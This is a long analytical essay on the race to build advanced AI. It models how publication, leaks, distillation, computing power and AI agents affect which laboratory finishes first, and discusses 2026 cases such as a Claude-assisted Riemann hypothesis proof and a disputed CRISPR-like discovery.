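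A firm that is behind can also publish to slow the leader down. According to *Guidance for reconciling patent rights and disclosure of findings at scientific meetings*, an invention that is already public does not qualify for a patent. A follower's paper can therefore make the leader's partial results unpatentable, so the leader has to discover something more. Suppose one of two equal firms needs one more idea and the other needs two. If such a paper forces both to find an additional idea, the leader's chance of winning falls from 75% to 69%. This tactic works only if the prize is a patent. A laboratory doesn't need a patent to build a powerful AI, so publishing would not slow the leader down and might give it an idea it lacked.

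Some information speeds up a rival without giving it any ideas. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn others. The warning helps people defend themselves, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a competitor may infer that it is falling behind and speed up. The laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from this, and in the model they stay silent more often. Paying laboratories to issue warnings produces more warnings, but over a wide range it also makes a competitor more likely to speed up after each one.

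Ding gives the example of OpenAI, which reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A rumour like that doesn't change k, but it can change the idea rates. If three ideas are missing, a laboratory twice as large as its rival wins 79% of the time. If a warning leads the rival to do 50% more research, this falls to 63%. News of a lead can also discourage a rival if the lead looks too large to overcome.

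### How quickly ideas spread in AI

When Bostrom wrote his paper, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. The companies allowed this partly to attract researchers, who prefer employers that let them publish and build a reputation. The leading laboratories have since become much more secretive about their methods. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. Companies still publish test scores and some safety findings. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software.

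Other companies release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Releasing a model this way doesn't necessarily reveal the ideas behind it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. This omission is significant if Patel and Han are right that better data has recently improved training more than better designs have.

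Open-weight models are nevertheless only a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long each major open-weight release came after the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The strongest American one, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release. Mozilla puts the typical lag at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, finds a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

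Having models reason at length before answering was a key idea, and it spread at about this speed. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 but tried to keep its training method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, with a paper describing its method. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind OpenAI's model.

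If a leading laboratory finds one key idea a year on average and everyone else has each idea four months later, the laboratory has at least one idea to itself only 28% of the time. Over a long project, nearly all of its ideas become public before it finishes, so the outcome of the race depends on the last one or two.

These lags are an imperfect measure of how fast ideas spread. They are based on models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A follower can also match a score without learning the leader's idea, by finding another method or using more computing power.

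The leading companies are close to each other too. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close to the top (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). This near tie is weak evidence of leaks. Shared ideas could explain it, but laboratories of similar size would also stay close together without sharing anything if progress consists of many small steps.

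### Staff who leave and models that copy

People also take ideas with them when they leave. Bostrom lists the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread, and the big laboratories recruit heavily from one another. This is partly why Carmack expects them to copy one another's results quickly.

A new hire's knowledge can matter far more than their labour. Suppose five ideas are needed, a team of ten has found three, and a lone researcher has found none. The lone researcher's chance of finishing first is about 1 in 29,000. If one of the ten joins her but brings no ideas, the pair's chance against the remaining nine is 0.1%. If the new colleague brings all three ideas, it is 8.7%. In practice, a former employee may know only part of the team's work, and contracts or trade-secret law may stop them from using what they know.

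*Distillation* is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It lets a company copy abilities without hiring anyone. American AI companies have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models, and US officials made similar accusations in September 2026. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

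People disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese models keep up, because Chinese developers also do their own research and read what others publish. The lags would look much the same whether distillation was the main reason or only one of several. If it is the main reason, the gap should widen a lot once American companies successfully block distillation, which would be better evidence than the lags.

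In the model of the race, distillation resembles a leak that helps followers catch up but not overtake. A company can distil only a model whose outputs it can obtain. If a laboratory uses its best model only for its own research, rivals cannot distil it, and the ideas behind it still give the laboratory an advantage. Distillation also doesn't reveal how a model was built, so a follower may gain little if it needs to understand one idea before it can find the next.

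### Openness and the option to slow down

Bostrom's main worry about openness is that it makes the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work near the frontier. He gives the example of a leader whose AI is finished except for six months of extra safety work. If a less careful rival is only weeks behind, the leader loses its lead by doing the work. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system less capable. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead could use it and stay ahead.

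Open-weight models are now less than six months behind by most of these measures. If a leader stopped for six months, anyone could therefore be able to download a better model than the leader's own. But if followers keep up largely through distillation, they would also slow down once the leader stopped releasing new models to copy.

Openness has advantages too. It makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and it lets outside researchers work on safety with up-to-date systems. Bostrom also thinks openness about safety techniques is good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.

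He considers a compromise in which a project publishes freely at first and becomes secretive near the end. Early openness may lose the project little, since old ideas would probably have spread by then anyway. However, a project that can stop publishing at any time has made no credible promise to share the final result. In the model, a large laboratory that stops publishing with three ideas left has a better chance of finding them all first than if it kept publishing. If it waits until only one is left, secrecy does not improve its chance of finding that idea first, though it may delay others in copying the finished system.

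## What happens when computing power and AI agents supply the ideas?

The calculations so far count only people. But AI researchers have to test many of their ideas on expensive computers, and they now leave much of the coding and some of the research to AI agents. If a company can raise its team's idea rate by buying more computing power and agents instead of hiring people, headcount becomes a poor guide to which team will finish first.

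*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects signs that this is already happening. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked technical workers how much AI had raised their productivity, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic put the gain at roughly four times in its report on Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures are self-reported and their sizes are hard to interpret, but all of them show increases.

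### When experiments are the bottleneck

OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for the final training runs of models it released and the other 90% for experiments, according to an estimate in the same paper. If researchers already have more ideas than their computers can test, adding another researcher doesn't get ideas tested any faster. The rate at which a team finds working ideas then depends on its computing power, so a team of ten with the same computers as a laboratory of 1,000 has an even chance of beating it, however many ideas are still needed.

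*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experimental computing power is the only input to better algorithms, partly to keep the forecast simple. N would then stand for computers instead of people in the race, so a team with twice its rival's hardware would have the odds given earlier for a team with twice the researchers.

Safe Superintelligence is close to the kind of team this would favour. But the $7 billion it has raised would pay for little more than a year of OpenAI's experiments, based on the 2025 estimates of OpenAI's spending. And if Sutskever is right that new ideas take little computing power to test, computing power is not the bottleneck.

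### Can more researchers make up for fewer computers?

In economics, the *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, the two inputs are useful only in a fixed proportion, like cars and steering wheels. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power caps progress however many researchers a laboratory adds, but above 1 there is no cap.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. Over that decade, computing became much cheaper relative to wages. A larger shift towards computing power in response suggests that computing power and researchers can replace each other more easily. Their first estimate is 2.58, which means researchers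 can replace computers quite easily.

The second estimate accounts for the growth of AI models. An experiment near the scale of the best current model needs far more computing power than it did ten years ago, so the price of each experiment rose even as the price of each calculation fell. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for cars and steering wheels.

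So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. Any constant fraction would give the same result, but a fraction that changed over time would not. The assumption also implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with several others a year later, calls the findings inconclusive.

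Even an elasticity slightly below 1 would matter a great deal. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an example with the standard formula. If C is computing power and L is research labour, each measured relative to today, and both have equal weight, the speed of progress is

[½C^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Forethought's example sets ρ at −0.2, so the elasticity is 0.83. If L grows without limit while C stays at 1, the second term vanishes and the speed approaches 2⁵, or 32. This agrees with Forethought's figure of about 30 times today's pace, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

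The next table gives the chance, calculated with the formula, that a team of ten finishes first when it has the same computers as a laboratory of 1,000.

| What limits research | Laboratory's speed relative to the team's | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power only | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both, with elasticity 0.83 | 6 | 14% | 2.3% | 0.45% |
| Both, with elasticity 1 | 10 | 9.1% | 0.65% | 0.057% |
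| People only | 100 | 0.99% | 0.00096% | 0.0000012% |

Equal hardware greatly helps the small team in every row but the last. In the second row, a hundred times as many people make the laboratory only six times as fast, but that still leaves the small team with about 1 chance in 220 of finishing first when five ideas are missing. A small, well-funded team can match a large laboratory only if people add almost nothing, or if only one idea is missing and the small team gets lucky.

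Skill at designing experiments could change these odds. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A team that can trust tests a tenth the size of its rival's can run ten times as many on the same computers. But the AI researchers Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how often small experiments can replace large ones, since some algorithms work well only at large scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, and a team with few computers could test an idea like that, see a modest gain, and drop it.

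### Copies as researchers

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that a company able to train a leading model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that within a few years it would be able to run many millions. Whitfill and Wu turn this into a formula. If K is the computing power available for running agents, A the efficiency of the algorithms and c the cost of running one agent as good as a human researcher, then a team with H people has

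N = H + AK/c

researchers. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 people, its rival has ten, and each can afford 100,000 such agents. The totals are 101,000 and 100,010, and the larger staff gives the laboratory a 51% chance of finishing first when five ideas are missing.

This assumes that an agent is as good as a person. Forethought warns that the first agents able to do all of the work might need thousands of seconds of computing for each second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts, about as many as a large laboratory might employ.

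Agents also make hardware more important, because they run on the same kind of computers as the experiments. If people and computing power contribute equally, with an elasticity of 1, ten times the computing power makes a human team about 3.2 times as fast. If agents do all the research, the team can run ten times as many researchers as well as ten times as many experiments, so it is ten times as fast. With three ideas missing, the team's odds of building the system first are about 10 to 1 with human researchers and 152 to 1 with agents.

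People still matter as long as there are tasks only they can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: each computer supplies more research, and the share of tasks that need a person shrinks. The distinction is useful here even though the paper leaves out computing power for experiments. If people have to do a tenth of the work on every idea, agents can make research at most ten times as fast. Any difference in speed between two laboratories that both reach this limit again depends only on their people.

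The agents may also be unable to find some ideas at all. If they can quickly find four of the five missing ideas and only people can find the last, teams are left racing for one idea, so automation can reduce a large team's advantage.

An idea that makes AI more efficient also lets the team that finds it run more agents. Suppose each key idea doubles a team's rate of discovery. When two equal teams need five ideas, the team that finds the first one wins 80% of the time, compared with 64% at fixed rates. This feedback reduces the advantage of starting out larger. A team twice as large as its rival wins 80% of these races, down from 85.5% at fixed rates, because the smaller team becomes as fast as the larger one if it happens to find the first idea.

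Real ideas may speed up research much less than this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index has recently made AI research about 9% more productive. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, the gain would have to be at least 15%. The paper describes the calculation as rough and suggests that the gain has been rising.

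### Why a hundred copies are not a hundred searchers

Pu, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Collaborative Principle Evolution via Evidence Transfer for Scientific Discovery*, prove a version of the rule for adding searchers together. They consider K branches of a search, each a separate AI system testing hypotheses in rounds. If branch j makes the discovery in any given round with probability at least pⱼ, independently of the others, the chance that nobody has made it after t rounds is at most

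exp(−t(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K))

When the probabilities are small and similar, K branches divide the expected time by about K, just as K independent researchers do.

All of this depends on the branches being independent. In another theorem, Pu and colleagues multiply the total that K branches learn by a factor for redundancy. This factor is close to 1 if the branches' evidence is complementary and close to 1/K if they all find the same evidence, in which case K branches together learn no more than one would.

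Copies of one model start with the same training, so they tend to have the same blind spots. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems at the first attempt. If its failures are independent, ten attempts will solve 89%. But suppose half the problems are beyond it, and it has a 40% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt. The first attempt still solves 20%, but ten attempts solve just under 50%, and further attempts add almost nothing.

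In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) calls this lack of diversity a severe limitation of today's AI. He writes that even if every copy were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects companies will eventually be able to make agents more varied than a human team.

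Pu and colleagues gave various AI systems 72 evaluations to search for the best candidate in each of six scientific tasks, such as designing antimicrobial peptides. On a task about superconductors, a plain team of agents scored zero in all six runs, three with each of two underlying models. Other systems built on the same models did score on this task, so the models were capable of it, but the plain team kept searching in a way that didn't work.

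Their own system, CoEvolve, runs three branches that start in different areas. The branches share test results, but each keeps its own interpretation of them, and the system filters out near-duplicates. Over the six tasks and both models, CoEvolve averaged 66.5% of the reference scale, while a single-branch version with the same number of evaluations averaged 57.0%. Only one of the models was timed, and with that model CoEvolve finished 1.8 times as fast and used 22% more text.

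So three branches completed their tests only 1.8 times as fast as one. If each tripling of the number of agents gave the same speedup, a hundred times as many agents would be about 12 times as fast. That is a long extrapolation from three branches, and the 1.8 measures how quickly they completed a fixed number of tests, which is not quite the same as how quickly they found good ideas.

The benefit of several branches also varied with the task. On five problems from AI-assisted research, CoEvolve beat the best published results by 16.7% on average, compared with 5.8% for the single branch and about 4.5% for ordinary coding agents. On the most open-ended of the five, CoEvolve's margin was 45.4% and the single branch's was 15.4%. On another, their margins were almost equal, at 15.5% and 15.4%. Each figure averages only three runs, and the single branch's results on the open-ended task varied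 widely.

Growth models account for duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes", by making the rate of discovery proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power of at most 1. Whitfill and Wu include such an exponent. Forethought's 2025 projections of automated AI research leave it out, which amounts to setting it at 1, so they probably overstate how much very large numbers of AI copies would discover. The exponent greatly affects the odds in a race. If one laboratory has a hundred times as many agents as another and five ideas are missing, its odds of winning are about 86 million to 1 with an exponent of 1, 1,750 to 1 with an exponent of 0.5, and about 50 to 1 with an exponent of 0.3.

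Trammell doubts that any fixed exponent is right, because it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test each improvement before they can start on the next. Some of the calculations in a training run also have to wait for earlier ones. So only a limited number of researchers can usefully work at any one time, and raising that limit takes better tools for dividing and combining their work.

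If two laboratories have both passed this limit, the one with ten million agents is no faster than the one with a million, and the winner would depend on how well each organises its agents. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied where the limit lies. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents start to repeat each other's work.

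Agents do have some advantages over human colleagues. A new copy can start with everything the others know, which avoids much of the training and explanation that slow down growing human teams. Trammell also presumes that AI models, unlike human researchers, won't be tempted to leave and start a competitor, so one of the main ways ideas leak out of laboratories would matter less.

### One mathematician and Claude

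On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

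Counting only people, this is the strongest evidence yet in favour of the lone researcher, since thousands of mathematicians had worked on the problem and the winning team had one human member. But one person writing a hundred lines a day would have taken over 460 years to write that proof alone. Its length is a poor measure of how many ideas it needed, though, since a version released five days later has only 76,000 lines.

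The other member of the team was Claude, and Alpöge's employer, Anthropic, decides who can use it and how much computing power it gets. Anthropic rents much of its hardware from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, so control of the computers matters more than ownership. If any mathematician with a subscription could have done the same, the proof is good evidence that small teams can now win. But if it took a model or an amount of computing power that only an insider could get, the winner was one of the world's largest AI companies, with one person in charge of the project.

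Mathematics also suits AI agents unusually well. A proof needs no large experiments, and a program like Lean can check whether it is correct, so thousands of failed attempts waste only the computing power used to produce them. But testing an idea for a better AI may require a long training run. The Riemann proof is therefore stronger evidence about what agents can discover than about how fast they could find the ideas still missing in AI.

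### 950 agents and a disputed discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. Together the agents worked for almost 20,000 hours, about as long as one person works in ten years. In early October the system's function was still unknown.

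Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the team there. The Copenhagen researchers had shared that work with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic had said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

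The team is harder to identify here than in Alpöge's case. Anthropic's account describes 950 agents on computers the company controls. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the biologists who chose where to look supplied some of the crucial ideas, and the agents did most of the searching. If he is right about the finding, an academic group made it first without a thousand agents. Anthropic's hardware would then have let the company catch up in a day, which is impressive.

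The dispute also shows a way for ideas to leak that hardly existed when researchers talked only to each other. Small teams increasingly think with AI owned by a much larger competitor. Suppose a lone researcher races a team of ten to find two ideas, the second building on the first. If neither side sees the other's work, her chance of finishing first is 2.3%. It falls to 1.6% if the team immediately learns everything she finds while she learns nothing from them. Anthropic's stated policy rules out two such leaks, through training on conversations and through access by its biologists. A small team that relies on a rival's AI has to trust that such rules are followed, or pay for its own computers.
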